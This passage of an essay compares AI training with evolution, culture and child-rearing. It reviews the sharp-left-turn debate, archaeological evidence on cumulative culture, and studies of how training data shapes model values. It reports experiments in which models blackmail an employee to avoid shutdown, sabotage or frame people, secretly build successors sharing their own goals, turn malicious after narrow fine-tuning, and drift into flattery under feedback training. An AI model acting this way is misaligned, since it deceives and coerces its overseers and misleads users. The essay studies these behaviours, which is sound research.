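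Models also contribute to what later models learn. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) noted that language models were already producing large amounts of internet content, the source of the next generation's training text. Developers can also pass things on directly by reusing a filtered collection of text, keeping a written specification of how their models should behave, and training a new model on answers from an old one.

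This comparison treats each model as one member of a lineage that changes from model to model. Inheritance can be far more exact than in people, because a company can copy a network's weights perfectly and continue training from there, as if a child could start life with a parent's adult brain. A new model can also draw on any number of earlier ones.

Engineering and commerce together determine which models are kept. Karpathy writes that companies show different versions of a model to large numbers of users and keep the versions that bring people back, which he calls commercial evolution. This is selection in the ordinary sense. But there are few companies and few generations, and developers change a lot between one model and the next, so the transmission term in the Price equation is probably much larger than the selection term. Most of the change is guided variation, and the developers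 who guide it are not part of the lineage of models. They can also return to an earlier version, whereas natural selection can't bring back an extinct species.

This may not amount to culture among the models themselves. Patel suggested that AI gets its cultural inheritance automatically, because developers can train models on one another's outputs or on the same text. Karpathy answered, "Yes and no." In 2025 he saw nothing among language models that resembled people leaving notes for one another and adding to a shared record. He wondered why a model couldn't write a book that other models might find inspiring or shocking.

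A comment on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* poses a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have developed knowledge that nobody had in 30,000 BC, without outsiders teaching them. If the models could do the same, they would have a culture of their own. They would still depend on human culture if they only rearranged what they had read before being sealed in. Models with fixed weights would have the added difficulty of fitting all their discoveries into notes that later copies could read.

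### The same engineers at every level

Nobody designed human genes. Parents and teachers choose part of a child's culture, but they can't decide what will hurt or taste sweet. An AI company, by contrast, can write the learning program, select the training text, set the rewards and decide which model the next one will start from. Nobody has comparable control at any stage of human development, so each of the four comparisons is wrong when it treats the outer process as unguided.

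Engineers can't fully predict what a network will learn. They can inspect the text and the score, but the patterns the network forms are often hard to interpret, and some may match no human concept. A developer who removes every recipe for poison from the training text may not know whether the model can still work one out from the remaining chemistry.

For that reason, it makes sense to choose the comparison that suits the question. Evolution is useful for asking whether training towards a score can produce something that has a different goal. A lifetime is a better guide to how rewards shape a particular learner. Culture helps explain where a model's knowledge and ideas of right and wrong come from, and a lineage helps explain how a habit might persist from one release to the next. A single model could raise all four questions. If it flatters its users, for instance, it may have been trained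 on a lot of flattery, earned approval for it in post-training, and learned from an earlier model that did the same.

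## Did culture cause humanity's leap in ability, and could AI repeat it?

The choice of comparison also affects forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve. Some alignment researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities jump across many fields at once while the training that made it behave well stops working. Soares gives a reason to expect both in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). An AI can learn the same general lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and then apply them almost anywhere. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers want. For example, an AI might let people switch it off in every video game it trains on, but resist once it understands what it would lose by being switched off.

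Soares's evidence comes partly from human history. Natural selection worked on animals for hundreds of millions of years, and then humans quickly surpassed all the others at flying high, flying fast and carrying cargo. Humans did this without redesigning their own brains, so Soares doesn't think an AI would have to rewrite itself to make a similar jump. He mentions the common reply that the human leap came from culture but doesn't argue against it. His own examples fit that reply fairly well, since nobody flew until the balloons of 1783, when our species was already about 300,000 years old.

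### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developed that reply into a full argument. A troop of monkeys goes through many billions of steps of learning over its members' lifetimes, but in Pope's account everything they learned disappears when they die. The next generation gets only a slightly different mix of genes, because some monkeys had more offspring than others. Humans go through the same cycle but also pass on part of what they learned, so their children have better material to learn from.

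How much this matters depends on how much faster brains learn than genes evolve. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns permanently enters the culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

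On this view, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but their abilities grew little until learning could build up across generations. The leap was sharp because nearly all earlier learning had been lost.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. To imitate evolution, they would have to start millions of small networks, let each take a billion learning steps, delete them all, adjust the starting program slightly and begin again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope grants that companies train each new model from scratch, which wastes the work that went into the old one. But each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If each uses ten times as much, recovering the work from all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the computing behind the newest.

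Pope thinks that if we know what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, then we can't learn anything from human evolution about how fast AI will improve. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and whose accidents therefore aren't evidence about the safety of other carmakers' cars.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast, in either of two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather and refine their own training data. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand. He also expects most alignment methods to survive technical advances with some ordinary engineering, and suggests testing this by picking a method and an advance at random and checking whether the advance breaks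 the method. He considers the training-data route riskier, because a model's values come much more from its data than from its architecture.

### What the estimate assumes

The figure of 100,000 depends on counting one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope considers this conservative because he thinks a brain update probably accumulates information better. But an update might slightly adjust how someone throws a ball, while a generation of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population. If a generation of selection is worth 1,000 updates, culture is only about 120 times faster, and if it is worth 120,000, culture is no faster.

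The figure of one part in 10,000 is also a guess. Much of what a child learns is the same for every child, such as how to walk or recognise faces, so passing it on would add nothing. But Pope counts only one brain, and a thousand people trying different things will discover more than one person can. Perreault's measurements of ancient technology support the direction of the estimate but not its size.

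Chimpanzees are harder to explain because they learn to use tools from one another, so some of their learning survives. If they kept just one part in a million of what they learned, then by the same arithmetic their culture would advance about 1,000 times faster than their genes, and they would presumably have much better tools by now. Something besides fast brains and a little copying must be necessary.

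### Did other animals waste their learning?

Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in 2023. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Offspring can also inherit useful microbes from their mother, and young beavers can inherit a dam. Passing on information outside the genes is so useful that it has evolved many times, and Kulveit finds it suspicious that such a large gain was still available to humans.

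Kulveit points to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. They make up about 10% of the cells in two regions of the monkey brain, which he takes as a sign that monkeys could copy a great deal. This is weak evidence, since monkeys have these cells but don't imitate much.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that other animals also have cumulative change and accurate transmission. For example, humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman think human culture differs in being open-ended.

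Pope answered that the animals already pass on as much knowledge as they can. A young chimpanzee benefits from what its mother knows, but its mother benefited just as much from her own mother, so knowledge doesn't accumulate. Each human generation can pass on more than the last, so the advantage keeps increasing. This would explain why chimpanzees haven't made a similar leap in ability, but Kulveit doubted that animals had reached their limit. Monkeys may be able to pass on more than they do, but gain too little from it to justify the time and energy.

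In Kulveit's account, culture started a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once, continued after they died, and discovered fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. Nobody knows what set it off, and the trigger may have been small. Kulveit imagines a world in which an ape that repeats one exact 128-bit string casts a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. The apes might already have ample capacity to pass on information, but they wouldn't get this gain until one of them found the string. Language may have worked a little like this, much as modems let the same telephone wires carry far more information.

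Pope replied that he hadn't set out to explain why humans in particular made the leap in ability. He wrote that many conditions may have been necessary, but one was a huge stock of wasted learning, and AI training has no comparable stock. Kulveit objected that this version was harder to refute and less relevant to AI. If any unused resource counts, the energy in firewood would count too.

Kulveit is right that Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the leap, and the cause is still uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't support the sharp left turn either. Kulveit shares Pope's distrust of other strong conclusions people draw from human evolution, including ones about sudden jumps.

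### How much can one case count for?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. He argued that if civilization had progressed steadily over millions of years, and people mostly tried to maximize their genetic fitness, anyone worried about AI would have found that reassuring, so the history we actually have must be at least slightly worrying.

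The logic is sound, but the effect may be small. Suppose a history like ours is 1.5 times as likely if AI is heading for a sharp left turn as it is if AI isn't. Someone who had given a sharp left turn a 20% chance should then raise that to 27%. A much bigger change is hard to justify from a single case whose cause is disputed.

Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's two routes to fast progress, AIs doing AI research and AIs producing training data, looked a lot like the human leap. The first resembles people working out how to teach other people, and the second resembles people writing textbooks for their children. He saw no reason why progress shouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies. He was also unimpressed by evidence that alignment methods carry over between existing models, because those models had similar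 abilities and the worry is about much more capable ones.

Steven Byrnes raised autonomous learning, in which a learner works things out with nobody supplying the answers. People can do this, and so can AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The language models of 2023 couldn't, but Byrnes expected later ones to. Pope suggested that this kind of learning mostly works where recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Mowshowitz thought it might be enough for the learner to judge answers usefully at all. Ethics has no agreed rules for deciding whether a theory is right, as chess has for deciding who won.

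Byrnes later reviewed the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He found reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AIs will act and how closely people will supervise them. He ended up mostly pessimistic.

### Three million years of teaching

Archaeologists can test some of these claims. The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago (Key, 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). The Oldowan tradition, in which toolmakers struck sharp flakes from stones, appears by about 2.9 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill and reinvented it. Toolmakers were therefore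 probably passing on some of what they learned to later generations millions of years before the leap, as Kulveit's argument requires.

For most of that time the tools stayed simple. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make them. Until 1.8 million years ago toolmakers used one to six steps, which is within the researchers' baseline range. They used four to seven over the next 1.2 million years, and five to 18 after about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to roughly the same period, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then people were fixing stone points to wooden shafts with adhesive, which is very hard to learn just by watching.

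In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) looked at teaching more directly. They listed 103 techniques and customs from the Paleolithic, including hammerstones, burials and eyed needles. They scored each one by the simplest kind of teaching that would reliably pass it on, using experiments with ancient techniques and studies of living societies. They then changed about 12% of the scores after asking specialists for their judgements.

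A learner could pick up the oldest items just by watching from nearby. Between about 2 million and 400,000 years ago, the most important method was deliberate demonstration, in which the expert might slow down or exaggerate a movement. Explanation during the task became the main method from around 300,000 years ago, and explanation without doing the task becomes noticeable only after about 75,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change, though they regard 200,000 to 100,000 years ago as a tipping point for modern language.

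The rate of new techniques rose much more steeply than this gradual change in teaching might suggest. Of the 103 items, 18 appeared in the first 2.7 million years and 52 in the last 100,000 years. This fits Pope's view that progress speeds up sharply once people pass on enough for later generations to build on. It fits the 128-bit spell less well, although such coarse dates could miss a sudden change that took a few thousand years.

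These findings can't show that better teaching caused the better tools, because Colagè and d'Errico inferred the teaching from the tools. A harpoon takes more explaining than a hammerstone, so a record of increasingly complicated objects will always imply increasingly elaborate teaching. The researchers did test whether the order of the items just reflects which ones survive well in the ground, and found no sign of that.

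Bodies were changing too. Key describes a projection at the wrist end of the bone leading to the middle finger. It steadies the hand under heavy loads and was present by 1.42 million years ago. Heavy stone tools may have favoured this projection, or may have become practical only because of it. Key also lists thought and language among the traits that evolved with tools. Pope's claim that brain architecture hardly changed while culture advanced rapidly is therefore more plausible for the last 50,000 years than for the last 600,000. Culture was probably necessary for the human leap, but the leap also relied on brains and hands that culture had helped to shape.

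### AI since 2025

Since Pope wrote, companies have begun using reinforcement learning to train language models on long chains of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. One reader of Pope's essay asked whether this makes AI more like evolution, with the chain as the inner learner and the training as the outer loop. Another replied that training can reinforce particular steps in a chain, whereas natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its young through its genes. The network also carries what it has learned about human values from one chain to the next, while each animal has to start learning from scratch.

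Both of Pope's routes to fast progress are now in use. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. This doesn't settle the argument between Pope and Mowshowitz, because both expected AI to speed up AI research and disagree about how much and how suddenly. If research becomes several times faster over a few years, with AI taking over one kind of task after another, Pope will have been about right. A speedup of a thousand times or more within a year or two would look much more like what happened to humans.

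Models also write, filter and grade training material for later models, though training on too much model output can degrade those later models. Progress has been especially fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. That supports Pope's view that learning on one's own depends on being able to recognise a good answer, and his forecast that abilities would grow where the data grew. He also expected AIs to have trouble improving their data without new experiments. That limits them less in mathematics than in biology, because a proof-checking program can supply new feedback indefinitely, while biological feedback requires lab work such as growing cells.

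Letting a model keep notes between conversations is the closest AI equivalent to human cultural transmission. Kulveit pointed out that a model's weights stay fixed in use, so it loses whatever it worked out in one conversation when the next begins. Pope attributed a similar waste to evolution, though a model loses much less in proportion than an animal does when it dies, because the model's weights survive the end of a conversation. AI development still has some wasted learning to recover. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in 10,000 contains a lesson worth keeping. Saving those would add 100,000 lessons a day.

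AI agents now often write notes to files that they or other agents read at the start of a later task, a practice Karpathy found missing among models in 2025. We can judge the value of these notes using Pope's distinction between a fixed advantage and a growing one. If notes only save an agent from reading the same manual twice, the benefit will soon level off, as it does for chimpanzees. The comparison with human culture will be much stronger if agents keep improving on one another's notes for months and become able to do things none of them could do at the start.

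All of this bears mainly on how fast abilities will grow. The evidence about alignment is harder to interpret. Companies still use human feedback and written principles to train models far more capable than those of 2023, as Pope expected, but agents still sometimes get around restrictions to finish a task. Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, though he might change his mind if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability, which he didn't specify, without a sharp left turn. So far, abilities have grown quickly without the sudden collapse in behaviour that he described, which is some evidence against his prediction. But people chose the training for today's systems and could correct it between models, whereas Byrnes worries about AIs that keep learning when nobody is checking what they learn.

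## How far does the choice of training data set an AI's values?

Developers who dislike how a model behaves can curate the data for the next one, which means choosing, filtering, weighting or writing its training text. A vegetarian family can keep meat out of its own kitchen but not out of a friend's house, whereas a model in pretraining learns only from the text its developers give it.

### Editing a culture

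Filtering removes text from the training data, such as pages that praise mass murder. Censors similarly remove material from a culture, and parents keep children away from bad company. Unlike a model, a sheltered child may go looking for what adults are hiding.

Weighting changes how often a model trains on a text. Developers might repeat a good encyclopaedia article five times and use each forum post once. This resembles biased transmission, except that the bias is the developer's instead of the learner's.

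Rewriting a training text, like guided variation, changes it before the learner sees it. But a hunter lengthens his harpoon line because he found on the ice that it was too short. Developers usually have another model rewrite millions of pages to a fixed instruction, and neither the developers nor that model has to act on the rewritten text.

Developers can also create text for training, such as rules, reasons for the rules, and stories about AIs that follow them. Societies similarly use scripture, school lessons and fables to teach values, though they usually reinforce the lessons with praise and scolding.

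### Sheltering a model

To compare these operations, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored each passage in a set of web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained models on different versions of that text. The models had 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Every model got the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it further on a small set of examples) with school maths problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken what a model has learned about refusing. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

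| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only passages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of passages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst passages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone seems to have made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. Rewriting kept the information but changed its context. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains why it is so painful. The refusals were dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and the moral education data consisted of such dialogues rewritten as articles.

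Adding the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and adding moral education lowered it by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. Their best result, 8.4%, also required putting a special marker in harmful passages during pretraining and using a program to steer the finished model away from text likely to lead to the marker. Because this method partly guards the model's output, the result is weaker evidence of what the model had learned.

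Before the maths training, all the models had refused nearly everything. Post-training had hidden the differences between them, and a little unrelated training revealed them again. The effect of curation therefore outlasted ordinary post-training here, though the test covered only one norm, refusing to help with harm, and not what a model does when it acts on its own.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also includes descriptions of AIs, from stories about HAL 9000 to research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. If most of these AIs behave badly, a model that has been told it is an AI may do the same. Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, warned of this in 2025 and called it "self-fulfilling misalignment".

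In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then tested all four models on thousands of two-option questions. In one, the model had to choose between building a successor that shared its developers' goals and building one that secretly shared its own.

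The model trained on ordinary text picked the bad option 45% of the time. Removing the text about AI from its training data lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

This effect is larger than we would expect from how frequent the text was. The good examples came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, while the filter for AI-related text had flagged about 46 billion. But much of the flagged text probably doesn't cover what an AI does when it could get away with cheating, whereas all of the invented documents do. The invented documents also matched the test closely, with about 2,800 good examples for each question, so the researchers kept back 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. The good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on these too, while the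 bad examples made no difference. This is decent evidence that the lesson carried over to new questions, although the same AI model had written both sets of questions in the same format.

The gap remained after post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The good examples didn't have to be included from the start. In one comparison after post-training, models chose badly 13.2% of the time with good examples throughout pretraining and 15.2% with good examples only in an extra stage at the end, which was about 1% of the total.

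The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it represented bad behaviour more clearly, which made it easier for post-training to teach it to avoid that behaviour. This agrees with what Maini and colleagues found about models trained on filtered text. Filtering may have helped in Tice and colleagues' study because it removed bad examples, and hurt in Maini and colleagues' study because it removed what the model needed to recognise bad requests.

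These results come from small models that chose between two written options, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less than the direct examples, perhaps because most of the words in a novel describe plot and scenery.

### Writing the rules down

Anthropic has written a long document, which it calls a constitution, on how its model Claude should think and behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the company trained models on text about this constitution. The main test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.

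Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't cover this kind of situation, and the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction worked here, perhaps because the stories described the characters' reasons and feelings as they made decisions, though Anthropic's researchers say they don't know which features of the stories mattered. The models and tests also differed from those of Tice and colleagues.

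Reasons seemed to matter more than examples of correct behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 cases in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour, which now included sabotage and framing people for crimes, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The models that learned only what to do seem to have been like people who copy a technique without understanding it. Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice were the most efficient training text, and 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of temptations. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised the advice to fit the constitution, so the quality of the writing mattered too.

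The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. Anthropic has used the methods in all its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, which never chose blackmail in these tests. It changed other parts of the training at the same time, so this result can't be attributed to the documents alone.

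A model may also learn what Claude is supposed to value without coming to value it, just as a child can say "in our family we don't eat meat" without minding eating it. Even after the training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a different name. In a later study, Anthropic tried a wider range of simulated workplaces and found more concerning behaviour, despite the progress on blackmail.

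### When the lesson wears off

Some values instilled through curated training data fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study compassion for animals because ordinary safety training hardly addresses it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports that treat animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

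They then trained both models on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 examples the models scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both scored 52%. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so even the original gap may have come more from the quantity of data than from its format.

This conflicts with what Tice and colleagues found. Dilution doesn't explain the difference, because their late-stage model kept most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens of good examples after some 4 billion tokens of post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, since they started from a model that had already been through post-training. But in a separate experiment they started from a model without post-training, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion.

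The training method may also matter, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh adjusted only a small set of added weights, while Tice and colleagues trained whole models. A value may also last longer when later training refers to it. Post-training constantly refers to the model as a helpful AI assistant, which could keep lessons about AI assistants in use, but it seldom mentions pigs. One result counts against this explanation. The documents never mentioned people, yet a model trained on them also scored higher on compassion for people than one trained on documents about city planning, and that advantage survived ordinary fine-tuning.

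### A little bad data

A small amount of text can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers about harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20% of answers to eight questions they picked to show the effect, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

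*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, and one model trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. The researchers found that the training had strengthened a pattern of internal activity that normally appears when a model processes text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern artificially made an ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better.

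Pretraining had therefore supplied the character, and the narrow training brought it out. One theory treats post-training in general as a choice among such characters. People also acquire more than the useful part when they copy an admired hunter's amulet along with his technique. The comparison is loose, because imitators could see the amulet, while the model filled in the rest of the character from its pretraining data.

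To find out where these characters come from, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar patterns in four smaller models. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make the models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI wrote from the same material did. The form of the text, or something in how models write, must therefore matter as well as its subject, so a developer who removed every villain from the fine-tuning data could still leave in text that makes a model malicious.

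The effect of training data also depends on the model being trained. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code. Only the two post-trained models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned in both runs. Vetter and colleagues saw misalignment in all four of their models, which had 7 to 27 billion weights, but they trained them on bad medical, legal and security advice and used a different test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how it would answer each question afterward.

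The damage is often easy to avoid or undo. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became malicious. In five of seven cases, stopping training early prevented the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with about 200 harmless examples, which also shows that a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour.

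Good pretraining doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment, which still occurred when Tice and colleagues pretrained models on documents about well-behaved AIs. Bad pretraining may make it worse, according to Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which "misaligned" was just a label for one of two ways of answering. When more of the pretraining examples had this label, the effects of later narrow training spread further on a hard task. Nothing in the language was actually harmful, so the result is about how habits generalise.

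### Whose culture reaches the model?

In all these experiments, researchers wanted to add or remove particular norms, but curation also changes which customs a model is trained on unintentionally. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label 5.6 million pieces of text by whether they contained cultural material, such as festivals, foods, social rules or stereotypes. It found such material in 65% of a pretraining collection, 12% of a set of instructions, 18% of a set used to train models on preferences, and 0.8% of a set for teaching reasoning.

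Much of this drop occurs because later training concentrates on maths, science and code. The share of cultural content also drops within individual subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88% of the pretraining text to 49% of the instructions and 36% of the preference data.

The funnel is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. The researchers labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the users' requests from later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival than a short request is. The pretraining sample also included as many documents from small languages as from most large ones, so it was more varied than typical pretraining data. Even human labellers often disagreed about what counted as cultural.

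Adding languages is only a partial remedy. In the data Sahu and colleagues examined, each new language added more places, but the share of cultural material stopped rising after the first few languages. How people collected the text mattered more. In one set of instructions written by volunteers around the world, 68% had cultural content.

A shortage of cultural material late in training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier, whereas the Polar Inuit lost the knowledge of how to build kayaks when they lost the people who made them. A model might still know from pretraining how the whale hunters of Lamalera divide a catch. But the later stages most influence how it treats the people it talks to, and they contain few situations where Lamalera's rules would be the right ones. At every stage, most of the cultural material was also facts and passing references rather than preferences or social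 rules in use, so a model can be good at trivia about a place and still give its people poor advice.

### Can developers raise an AI like a child?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even perfectly chosen training data wouldn't be enough to give an AI human values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider why onlookers wince when someone drops a rock on their own toe. They guess that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and that feeling some of the other person's pain was a side effect. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as things unlike itself.

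They accept that culture shaped human values. They say the Christian belief that God made all people played an important role in ending slavery, and suggest that it spread partly because it led Christians to send missionaries. But they argue that such ideas had the effects they did because of "our exact brain makeup". Another species would have reacted differently to each event, and these differences would have compounded over its history. So an AI trained on our books wouldn't necessarily end up with our values.

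The experiments rule out one version of this argument, in which written norms have little effect on a learner without human drives. Text alone greatly changed how models behaved, sometimes in situations the text hadn't described. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the same culture affects different minds differently, and several of the results support this. Few parents would expect harmless text to make a child more willing to help with harm, or stories of treachery to improve a child's behavior. Yet training on harmless text made one model more willing to help with harm, and training on stories of treacherous AIs made another behave better after post-training.

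However, developers don't need a model to react as a child would. They can train a model on a text, measure how it behaves and change the text, which nobody could do with the history of Christianity. This method is good for any behaviour that a test can reveal, but weaker for the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, an AI powerful enough that its first serious failure can't be corrected.

The tests also don't show whether a model cares about the norms or only predicts what an assistant would do. Tice and colleagues describe theirs as measuring how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. Byrnes's sociopath, who knows the norms but gets little reward from approval, could do well on such a test. The difference may hardly matter as long as a model acts out the assistant it has read about, but it would matter much more if long training on other rewards gave the model a reason to stop.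 Researchers could test this by giving the curated text to only one of two large models, training both on rewards that conflict with the written norms, and comparing them in unfamiliar situations. None of these studies included that comparison.

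## Does human feedback select an AI's values?

A model that has only been pretrained can answer a question patiently or insultingly, because its training text contained both kinds of answer. Developers narrow this range in post-training, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They can then train the model on people's judgements of its own answers, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

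The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should prefer A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead should raise that to 88%. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

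The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and it becomes less reliable for answers unlike those they compared. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × distance

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. If an answer's share is how often the model gives it in reply to a particular request, then

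new share = old share × exp(r/β)/Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new shares add up to 100%.

Suppose people ask a model to review their short stories, which aren't very good, and it has three ways of replying:

| Review | Starting share | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the faults | 70% | 0 | 45% | 2% |
| Praises something, then lists the faults | 29% | 1 | 50% | 34% |
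| Only praises | 1% | 2 | 5% | 64% |

Pure flattery is still rare after training with the larger penalty, but it dominates after training with the smaller one, even though the starting model hardly ever flattered anyone.

An answer with a starting share of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so by the formula, an answer the starting model gives once in a trillion times would reach 59% at β = 0.25 if it scored seven points more than everything else. Real training would almost certainly miss that answer, because the model learns only from answers it writes. Training can still lead to new behaviour in small steps. Once the model often praises weak stories, it will sometimes call one a masterpiece, which it might never have done before, and raters can then reward that too. Similarly, dog breeders choose only among the dogs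 they have, but after enough generations they get dogs unlike any they started with.

The formula also predicts what happens to any particular trait of the answers. Give each answer a score s for the trait. As 1/β rises, so that feedback selects more strongly, the average of s changes at the rate

cov(r, s)

This is because each answer's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the current average. At the start of the example, 30% of the reviews contain some praise, and the covariance of praise with reward is 0.217. Raising 1/β from 0 to 0.1 should therefore add about 2.2 percentage points, and the full formula gives 32.2%. The covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, with reward in place of the number of learners. There is no transmission term, because a given review contains the same amount of praise whichever version of the model writes it.

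### Traits that nobody rewards

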